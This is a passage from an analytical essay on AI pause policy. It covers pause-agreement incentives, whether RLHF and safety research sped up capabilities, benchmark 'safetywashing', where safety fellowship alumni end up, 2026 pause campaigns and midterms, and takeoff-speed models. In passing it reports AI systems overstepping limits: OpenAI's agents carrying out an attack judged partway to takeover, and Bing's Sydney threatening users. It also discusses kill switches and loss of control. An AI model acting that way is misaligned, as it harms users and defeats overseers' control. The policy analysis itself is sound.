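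Governments' beliefs about the danger could matter as much as monitoring. Gan assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if one country cheats while the other waits. If governments put that chance at 34 percent or more, they would no longer gain from cheating, even without monitoring. Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which racing against a cautious rival is not worth the risk.

But fear of a race can also weaken an agreement. A country that caught its rival cheating might keep waiting because it thought a race would be too dangerous, and a rival that expected this would have little reason to fear being caught. When Gan uses the takeoff model's own estimates, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is not believable until safety research has made a race less deadly. Under those estimates, the agreement can hold only between about the sixth and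 tenth months of the pause.

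## How much safety research and safety careers have added to capabilities

If a month of preparation removes as much danger as Gan supposes, safety researchers who make dangerous AI arrive a few months sooner do serious harm. Nobody has directly measured how much sooner their work has made it arrive. The available evidence is a detailed argument about one method (RLHF), several studies of benchmarks, and incomplete records of where people trained in AI safety work.

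### RLHF and ChatGPT

A language model fresh from its main training run is good at continuing text but doesn't reliably do what people ask. RLHF changes this in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. People say which answers they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences.
4. Further training adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

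The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model simply learns to imitate good answers that people have written or picked out.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. He had seen RLHF as a first step. The problems he cared about most come later, when AI systems do work that people can't easily judge, or behave well only until they can get away with behaving badly. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if it worked.

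After the first experiments succeeded, Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which improved the results until they seemed good enough to use in products. Some members began putting them into products, and that effort grew into a separate team.

He thought this had done little to speed up AI, because imitation worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also thought that without it, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top 10.

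Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He added that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT came out, except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

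Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT went viral mainly because ordinary people could easily talk to it. In his view, people had not noticed how good language models had become, and they would have found out by the time GPT-4 was released in March 2023. If so, ChatGPT brought that discovery forward by less than four months.

Two comparisons offer evidence of how much RLHF itself mattered. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 by supervised fine-tuning and the next with RLHF. Christiano saw only modest differences between them, though their original training data may also have differed. The other comparison is with Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which soon began threatening and insulting users. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF,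 and concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell the product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

Both comparisons fit a third commenter's guess that RLHF only slightly improves a model's good answers but does much more to prevent bad ones. Preventing bad answers can matter more to a company than improving good ones, because a few shocking answers can make a chatbot impossible to sell. If the guess is right, RLHF was commercially important largely because it worked as a safety method.

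Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they used numbers. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano accepted an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending.

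The example from the start, in which each year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by a fifth, gives a rough idea of what these delays are worth:

| Estimate | Powerful AI arrives earlier by | Cut in risk needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work from 2017 to 2020 | A few days | About 0.2% |
| Christiano, for the release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 0.4 to 1.7% |
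| Habryka, for the release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 3.4 to 6.6% |

Even if RLHF were entirely responsible for ChatGPT, it would have needed to lower the risk by only about 7 percent to break even on Habryka's highest estimate. That seems possible for a method that later alignment research builds on. But the calculation leaves out Habryka's main worry, that more companies, and less careful ones, would join the race and make regulation harder.

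It is also unclear how much the early start improved safety. Christiano had hoped to move on quickly to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He expected these methods to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the model size they needed by a factor of about a hundred. He considered this the best argument that his work had not mattered, because safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on other problems. He also thought that safety-minded people had probably done more harm by helping to train large language models than by developing RLHF. That fits the history of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which they played a larger part and may have sped up progress by more.

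Some of the disagreement was about how to divide blame. Christiano objected that if every important event in AI got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than all the investment. A commenter replied that this can happen without any mistake. If two founders could not have started a company without each other, each is responsible for the whole company, and their shares add up to 200 percent. RLHF, GPT-3 and Microsoft's money could all have been necessary for ChatGPT in the same way.

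### Benchmarks that mix safety with capability

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models get smarter, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen.

The researchers gave each model a capabilities score based on 12 tests covering mathematics, medical knowledge, common sense and other areas. The score combined the test results in the way that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among chat models. They then ranked 26 chat models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number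 means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages; researchers use it to study how to supervise AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Its answers suit people's preferences | 0.79 |
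| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It doesn't fill gaps in a story with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids unethical behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the first four benchmarks in the table are capability tests too. The last three may differ because they test what a model tends to do, while several of the first four test whether it can give the right answer. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlations.

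These correlations are weak evidence about whether safety research speeds up AI. TruthfulQA scores could rise with capability even if no safety researcher had made a model more capable, because smarter models know more facts. But researchers who try to raise the score may end up doing ordinary capabilities research without realising it. Ren and colleagues think this happened in research on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They found that much of the work consisted of getting models to answer more questions correctly, and that people increasingly used the term for methods of making models better at maths.

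Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for most of the analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One bias measure, often the only one that companies report for a new model, tracked reasoning ability more closely than it tracked other bias tests.

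They also found that how a test is scored can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that use another AI model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever the benchmarks were supposed to measure, so some of the links between safety and capability could come from the format of the tests. Their findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. One test asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Models' standard scores on it had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but a model could get 0.69 out of 1 by calling every record unsafe. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, though all five could tell some safe records from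 unsafe ones. When Wang and colleagues instead counted how many safe records each model correctly identified, the correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 once they had tested 20.

That drop is a reason for caution about any correlation based on a few models. The 26 models in *Safetywashing* are a better sample, but some came from the same developers. Later studies with different models also found that many safety scores rise with capability, so that general finding is fairly secure, but the exact correlation for any one benchmark is much less certain.

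### Evaluations, interpretability and mixed research

Safety evaluations can also help capabilities by giving developers a target. One example is GPQA, a set of very hard science questions meant to support experiments on how human experts could get truthful information from AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between GPQA scores and capability. GPQA has since become an ordinary test of AI systems, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues used it as one of their two measures of capability.

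The same worry applies to organisations. One forum commenter thinks the evaluation group METR underestimates how much its work speeds up AI. But any rule that slows AI down has to rely on some measure of capability. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to test companies' internal models so that the government can tighten or loosen its limits. It suggests keeping some of the tests private so that companies can't train for them. Secrecy would also make those tests less useful to developers as a target.

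Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, could help capabilities in a different way. Researchers who find out why a model makes a certain mistake can fix it, and if they find that part of a model does nothing useful, they can design one that needs less compute. A tool that only detects deception in a finished model, though, might do little to help anyone build a better one. Interpretability is popular with people entering the field, so even a small effect per researcher could add up, but nobody has a good estimate of that effect.

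The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities. In its proposal for minimum shares of compute, the group assumes that the spillover from the 25 percent set aside for safety equals another 5 percent spent on capabilities, so a chip used for safety research would help capabilities a fifth as much as one used for capabilities research.

Under that assumption, the effect of spillover depends on how much direct capabilities research companies do. If they could use only 5 percent of their compute for it, spillover would double the effective amount, and by Gan's square-root rule capabilities would advance about 41 percent faster. Gan describes an unregulated company as using 50 percent of its compute for capabilities and 5 percent for safety. There, the same spillover would speed up progress by about 1 percent, or a few days over an 18-month takeoff. Spillover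 is therefore a minor problem today but could become a serious one under strict limits on capabilities research. That strengthens the group's case for making companies publish their safety results.

### Where people trained in AI safety go

According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Estimates of how many people work on capabilities are much rougher. Forum writers often use 10,000, but they usually say they made the number up.

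The best-known training programme is MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of participants in its first four rounds. Of the 72 who answered, 49 percent worked on AI alignment or control at an organisation, 29 percent did alignment research independently, and only one person (1.4 percent) worked on capabilities.

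That figure depends on debatable choices about whom to count and how to classify them. MATS originally published 7 percent, then removed two people who had not finished the programme in time to count. It also left out two others in capabilities work because they answered late. The three alumni who belonged in the capabilities category described their jobs as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and work on safety-related startups. Pretraining is a model's main training run, so two of the three were helping to build frontier models, though one also worked on alignment. MATS generally counted people on safety teams at frontier companies as working on alignment, regardless of whether their research helped the company's products.

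Only 46 percent of alumni answered, so about 85 did not. Those who had moved to capabilities may have been less keen to tell a safety programme about it. If a quarter of those who didn't answer were working on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 14 percent.

A newer MATS survey, from 2025, is less useful for this purpose. It had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to take part. In the most recent group, 94 percent reportedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier company. Unless nearly everyone had two jobs, these categories overlap too much to show who works on safety.

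A researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum looked up the profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 4.5 percent worked at frontier companies outside their safety teams. This was a quick count that relied partly on AI tools and personal judgment, but it includes people who would have ignored a survey.

Someone at MATS has since said that career data collected over time show eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, compared with 56 to one in the 2024 survey. Different definitions might explain some of the gap, but the later figure suggests that the survey understated drift into capabilities work. The same person guessed that a typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they also considered ten reasonable. On either guess, eight to one is far better than the programme needs to offset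 its alumni's capabilities work.

Such guesses are based on Christiano's argument about the sizes of the two fields and on the assumption that recruits are typical. A programme could send hundreds of ordinary researchers into safety and still do harm if it also trained one person who started another frontier company.

### Whether to count the companies

When Asya Bergal published *The case for AI safety capacity building work* in March 2026, the main point of dispute was how much safety research and safety careers have added to capabilities. Capacity-building means getting more people to work on a problem, for instance through fellowships, student groups and career advice. Bergal helps fund it at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

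Her main evidence that it works is a 2023 survey of people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. Asked to name the four biggest influences on their careers, 60 percent included a programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25 percent. This is good evidence that such programmes influence careers, but the survey covered people the funder already considered promising. It would have missed anyone who went through a programme and then lost interest in safety, although it included some employees of AI companies.

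One commenter asked how many people these programmes had sent into capabilities work. Another replied, using invented numbers, that if there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sends 500 people into each improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. A third objected that some of the alumni counted under safety may be doing harm, by making today's models reliable enough to sell with methods that will fail on much more capable ones.

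One commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, results of capacity-building, and that anyone who counts them should probably conclude that capacity-building has been "strongly net negative to date". The commenter was not sure whether the three companies should count.

Bergal answered that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies should also credit it with the whole movement to prevent an AI catastrophe. She doubted that the companies had sped up AI enough for the world to lose much useful preparation, and thought that without the movement people would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. Habryka agreed that the benefits should be counted as broadly as the harms, but found it quite plausible that the net effect was still negative.

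An example with invented numbers shows how either view could be right. Suppose that the field has 1,000 people, that it would have had 400 without capacity-building, and that dangerous AI is five years away. The extra 600 people will do 3,000 person-years of work, which would take the other 400 seven and a half years. If only safety research matters, the companies would have to have brought dangerous AI forward by that long to cancel the gain. But suppose each lost year would also have given governments and the public time to prepare, making it worth ten times the research those 400 people do in a year. Then bringing dangerous AI forward by nine months would be enough to cancel the gain.

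| What an extra year is worth | Speedup that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| The research 400 people do in it | 7.5 years |
| Ten times that research | 9 months |

If the AI companies that worried people helped start don't count as results of capacity-building, then capacity-building does well by both measures. If they do count, anyone who thinks they sped up the industry by two years should call capacity-building a success by the first measure and a failure by the second. Nobody disputes that worried people helped start these companies, so more history about who introduced the founders to investors won't settle whether to count them.

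The past may also be a poor guide to new programmes. Bergal expects the effect on capabilities to be much smaller from now on, because so many people outside the community already put money and effort into AI. Habryka would judge programmes separately, since he considers some extremely good and others extremely bad. He asks whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or to jobs where they help others understand what is going on. A fellowship that sends its graduates to frontier companies looks worse by that test than in its alumni survey, even if they all join safety teams.

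### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

A company could measure some of the spillover from safety research by training a model with and without a safety method, then comparing the two versions' abilities and how much customers use them. OpenAI's two versions of GPT-3.5 allowed a similar comparison, but outsiders could not tell what else had changed. The AI Futures Project has suggested that auditors could also estimate how much a company would gain by using insights from its safety research in its frontier models. A few years of such estimates could replace the assumed ratio of one fifth with a measured one.

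To learn how safety training affects careers, programmes would need to record which team each person they trained joined, and check again after several years. They would also need to know what those people would have done otherwise. MATS could find this out more easily than most programmes because its mentors rank finalists before making offers. In 2026 about 2,200 people applied, roughly 600 reached the final stage, and about 120 received offers. Comparing people who just got in with those who just missed out would show how far the fellowship itself moves people into safety or capabilities work.

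No experiment of this kind can show what would have happened without OpenAI or Anthropic. Old planning documents from Google and Meta might help by showing how large a language model each company meant to train before GPT-3 and ChatGPT changed its plans.

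## What pause campaigns have changed so far

Nobody can know how the past few years would have gone without the pause campaigns, or without OpenAI. Researchers can still trace who backed each appeal and what happened next. By early December 2026, no government had stopped companies from training more capable models, but the leaders of the largest AI companies had begun to say that AI should advance more slowly. Campaigners can reasonably claim some of the credit for this change, though how much is unknown.

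### From the 2023 letter to the company leaders

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, but no major AI company paused. Elon Musk signed it, then announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Signing did not require him to give up anything, and the other signatories had no way to make him observe the pause.

Two years later, people in AI safety still thought they were losing. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that, as Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation, its writer posted that the AI safety community "keeps losing every single major policy fight". Within a day of that post, Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a compromise and the moratorium failed. AI safety groups were only some of its opponents, but its failure left states free to write their own safety laws.

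The October 2025 statement against superintelligence attracted a broader coalition. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right. In a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. The Center's newsletter doesn't give the poll's sample size. No government has adopted the proposed ban. Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no detail about how a ban would work. Scott Alexander replied that showing broad agreement can motivate people to work out the details.

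The employees' letter of July 2026 had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei signed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to word it and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The letter had far more support from inside the industry than the 2023 letter, but its request was much weaker. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

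Four days before the employees' letter, Microsoft and others published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counted 235 companies supporting it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Someone can consistently support both letters, but open-weight models make a slowdown harder to enforce because nobody can take them back once they are public.

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that went much further than the employees had. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) calls for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the United States would also try to stop other countries from building.

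Amodei published his first essay on pacing nine days later. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders responded within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that companies need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. None of the four asked for the pause that campaigners wanted.

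The subject reached the United Nations later that month. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the appeals but wanted governments to license AI companies and halt recursive self-improvement, which none had agreed to do.

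### Laws, restrictions and actual delays

Two members of the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that this power would cover a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The power would help in an emergency, but it is much narrower than a pause on training new models. Congress has not passed this bill or Sanders's.

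The year's toughest federal restrictions seem to have come more from fear of hacking than from pause campaigns. Nolan reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found that it had similar capabilities. Axios traced the government's new role to April, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had learned to find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. These restrictions affected the use of finished models and left companies free to train new ones.

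In August, the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release, according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. States have passed binding laws on frontier AI safety, but none has ordered a halt to training. The laws' lead sponsors called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

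Companies have made some small changes on their own. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July attack and shut down the research model involved. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had, and said OpenAI could begin safety work without waiting for a new law. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research and its six-week postponement of a training run are the clearest delays since September.

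In the opening example, where each year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by a fifth, a six-week delay in dangerous AI would lower it only from 32 to about 31.2 percent. One company postponing one model will probably delay dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because its competitors keep going. METR's November finding that AI was nearly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress also suggests that the industry has not slowed overall.

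### The 2026 midterms

In November, Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, which would leave them needing only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump would still have to sign the bill, which Hashim considers more likely than before but far from certain.

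That could be the biggest change in AI policy so far, so it matters whether voters were asking for it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) quotes an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Gage gives no sample size, and the question combines AI with data centres. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The poll result and Hashim's view could both be true, since many people who cared about AI would have voted for the same party anyway.

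Much of the anger was about things other than losing control of AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages about holding technology companies to account in the advertising for 136 races for federal office or state governor. It found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some candidates warned about AI's dangers. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to emphasise how widely they used it.

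Gage reports that groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on elections, of which $27.9 million came from groups that favour faster development. The rest came from AI safety groups and from what Gage calls AI populists, who mainly object to who controls the technology. Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, lost all three competitive races it entered. Public First, a safety network that received $40 million from Anthropic, did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans.

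| Who spent the money | Candidates Gage names | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, supporting Democrats | 4 | All won |
| Public First, supporting Republicans | 5 | 1 won |
| Leading the Future, supporting Republicans in competitive races | 3 | All lost |
| AI populist groups, opposing Republicans | 9 | All lost |
| AI populist groups, opposing a Democrat | 1 | Lost |

Two of the Republicans appear twice, so the table covers 20 people. Someone who ignored the spending and guessed that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right about 18 of them, so these results are almost no evidence that AI safety money wins elections. They may still change how politicians behave, because members of Congress who feared the industry's money have seen it fail.

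A Manhattan primary is better evidence because both candidates were Democrats. Pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Fortune (2026) reported that Bores lost to Micah Lasher and that no AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher. Pro-safety groups outspent the industry by more than two to one and still lost, but one race isn't enough to tell how the spending affected the result.

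Voters had a more direct effect on data centres. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. If so, the biggest physical limit on AI could come from people worried about their electricity bills. Limits on data centres would also keep a hardware overhang from growing, unless companies built abroad instead.

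### What caused the shift

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents, and did not credit campaigners. His account fits the timing well, because campaigners had argued their case for three years without persuading him, while the evidence he cites was new.

The incident cannot explain everything, though. Anthropic called for the ability to coordinate a pause in early June, more than six weeks before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after the disclosure, and the employees' letter appeared a week after it. Both efforts had probably started earlier, since people rarely write a bill in two days or get more than a thousand employees of rival companies to sign a letter within a week. The incident may have helped these efforts mainly by winning them attention and support.

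Another explanation is that the companies are acting in their own interest. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. The midterms were 51 days away at the time, and Sanders was demanding a ban. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect existing companies from competition.

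Events since then don't fully support either side. Anthropic has slowed itself a little, which a company interested only in appearances might have avoided. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though companies can have several reasons for such a delay. But these delays are far shorter than those Amodei wants for everyone, and the leading companies would benefit if a common slowdown preserved their positions. Self-interest helps explain the timing of their public statements, but it doesn't show that their worries are insincere.

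Years of advocacy probably mattered most in shaping how people responded to the new evidence. When Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, he could name METR as an organisation ready to do the work. Sanders quoted Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack independently and thought it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. He also cited the employees' letter and warnings from company leaders. Without people who had spent years thinking about loss of control, politicians might have treated the attack as an ordinary security breach.

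Pause campaigns account for only part of this kind of influence, which comes from the whole AI safety community, including people inside companies. Protests and open letters may have made milder proposals look moderate, as supporters of radical campaigns often argue, but they may just as easily have made those proposals harder to discuss. No evidence distinguishes between these effects. The attack and the advocacy could both have been necessary for the shift, as with the causes of ChatGPT's success.

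The role of insiders is also hard to classify. Jacob Coxon, who had previously trained models at OpenAI, left Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". AFP and ABC News both linked the leaders' statements to the alarm that followed. People took Coxon's warning seriously partly because he had helped build the models, so defenders of working inside AI companies can also claim some of the credit.

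### Whether the campaigns did harm

Early alarms can make people less willing to believe later ones. If a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, campaigners should lose more credibility the more confident their warning was. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a group of campaigners is right about AI, and that there is no danger if they are wrong. If the campaigners say there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within three years and nothing happens, the listener's estimate that they are right should fall to about 47 percent. If they say 90 percent instead, it should fall to about 9 percent.

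The 2023 letter gave no date for a catastrophe, so its signatories should have lost little credibility when three years passed without one, but people do not always reason that way. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei blamed part of the backlash against AI safety on people who used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures before they had evidence to justify them.

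Mowshowitz rejected this explanation in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and partly on people who treated the absence of disaster as proof that the warnings were overblown. But he accepted that campaigners had sometimes overreached. He wrote that the pause letter "was a mistake" and that he had said so at the time. He made a similar complaint about draft laws with compute thresholds he thought were too low.

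Mowshowitz wants people to speak plainly about AI takeover, so his criticism of the letter is more telling than the same criticism from an opponent of regulation. It is still a judgment about how people reacted, and no study has measured how much credibility was lost because of the letter. The letter did not do enough lasting damage to stop Altman, Hassabis and Amodei from calling for a slower pace in 2026. They might have done so sooner if the letter had not tied the idea to a demand they thought premature, but there is no direct evidence of that either.

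Partisan division is a more immediate danger. More than 130 Democratic campaigns used messages about technology companies, Trump opposes international rules, and the best-known pause bill comes from one of the Senate's most left-wing members. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, a future Republican government might repeal whatever Congress passes in 2027.

So far, the parties are less divided over AI than the election results make them look. Republicans backed by Public First mostly lost, but Republicans lost almost everywhere that year. The Kill Switch Act has a Republican sponsor, and the backlash that made the industry's political groups change tactics was bipartisan, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026)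 that his party should win the issue back by turning Trump's AI accord into law. Campaigners would be much better off if the parties competed to be tougher on AI than if they fought over whether the danger is real.

Money from Anthropic creates a different problem, because voters who see AI safety as one company's campaign against another have good reason to distrust it, even if the policies are sound. After winning in Manhattan, Lasher promised not to take his "cues" from either of the AI companies that had taken an interest in the race. Pause campaigners could suffer from voters' distrust even if they have taken none of the money, and even though they, unlike Anthropic, want companies to stop.

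There is little evidence about whether campaigns have alienated researchers. Ball criticised the 2025 statement for its lack of detail, yet signed the employees' letter nine months later. Hassabis rejected the 2023 letter but later came to support a slower pace. Both men seem to have objected to particular demands without turning against all efforts to slow AI down. Any researchers who lost interest in safety because of the campaigns would be much harder to find, since they would have had no reason to sign anything.

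## Whether takeoff-speed estimates and cybersecurity are useful on every view

People who disagree about a pause often agree that somebody should estimate how fast takeoff would be and that AI needs better cybersecurity. Both are therefore candidates for clearly useful work, meaning work that lowers the chance of catastrophe whether takeoff is short or long, whether or not a pause happens, and whether progress after a pause is gradual or sudden. But each covers several activities, and some meet this definition much more easily than others.

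### How to estimate the length of takeoff

An estimate of takeoff speed is a forecast of how long takeoff will last, not when it will begin. Someone could expect takeoff to begin in 2040 and last three months, or to begin next year and last a decade.

The length depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research, how much harder each advance is to find than the last, and how fast companies add compute. The first factor speeds progress up, and the second slows it down. Suppose AI has doubled the speed of research. If the next doubling requires 1.4 times as much research as the last, it takes 0.7 times as long. If it requires 2.4 times as much, it takes 1.2 times as long, and progress slows down.

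Small differences in this ratio matter enormously. If the first doubling takes six months, later ones add up as follows:

| Each doubling takes | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 17 months | 19 months |
| As long as the last | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 45 months | 13 years |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates this ratio for a company whose AI has fully automated research and then improves only in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. But in 38 percent of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 percent each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

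Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* is more confident that progress would accelerate. It compares how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the research effort behind it has been growing, and concludes that software probably improves faster. It argues that AI could therefore become dramatically more capable within months, even without more chips. Forethought accepts that limited compute for experiments and the months needed to train each new model would slow this down.

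More compute lets researchers run more experiments, so it shortens takeoff too. Gan's equations roughly imply that the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff would take about 32 months if compute stopped growing, and about 30 months if AI got no better at helping with research after the start. If both were true, it would take almost seven years.

The AI Futures Project's full model combines the ingredients in three stages:

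1. It extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, to find when AI will automate coding.
2. It estimates how long AI will then take to match the best human researcher's taste. This depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is, and how fast it improves.
3. It follows AI as it improves without human researchers, until progress reaches some limit.

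The group runs the model many times with different inputs. In some runs, the last stage leads to superintelligence within months. In others, progress stalls until companies add more compute. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, adjusted the results for things the model leaves out, such as AI that helps to build chips. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30 percent chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would do so within three years. The 18-month takeoff is an illustration and stops at a slightly earlier milestone, but it is consistent with these estimates.

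### What companies' own data show

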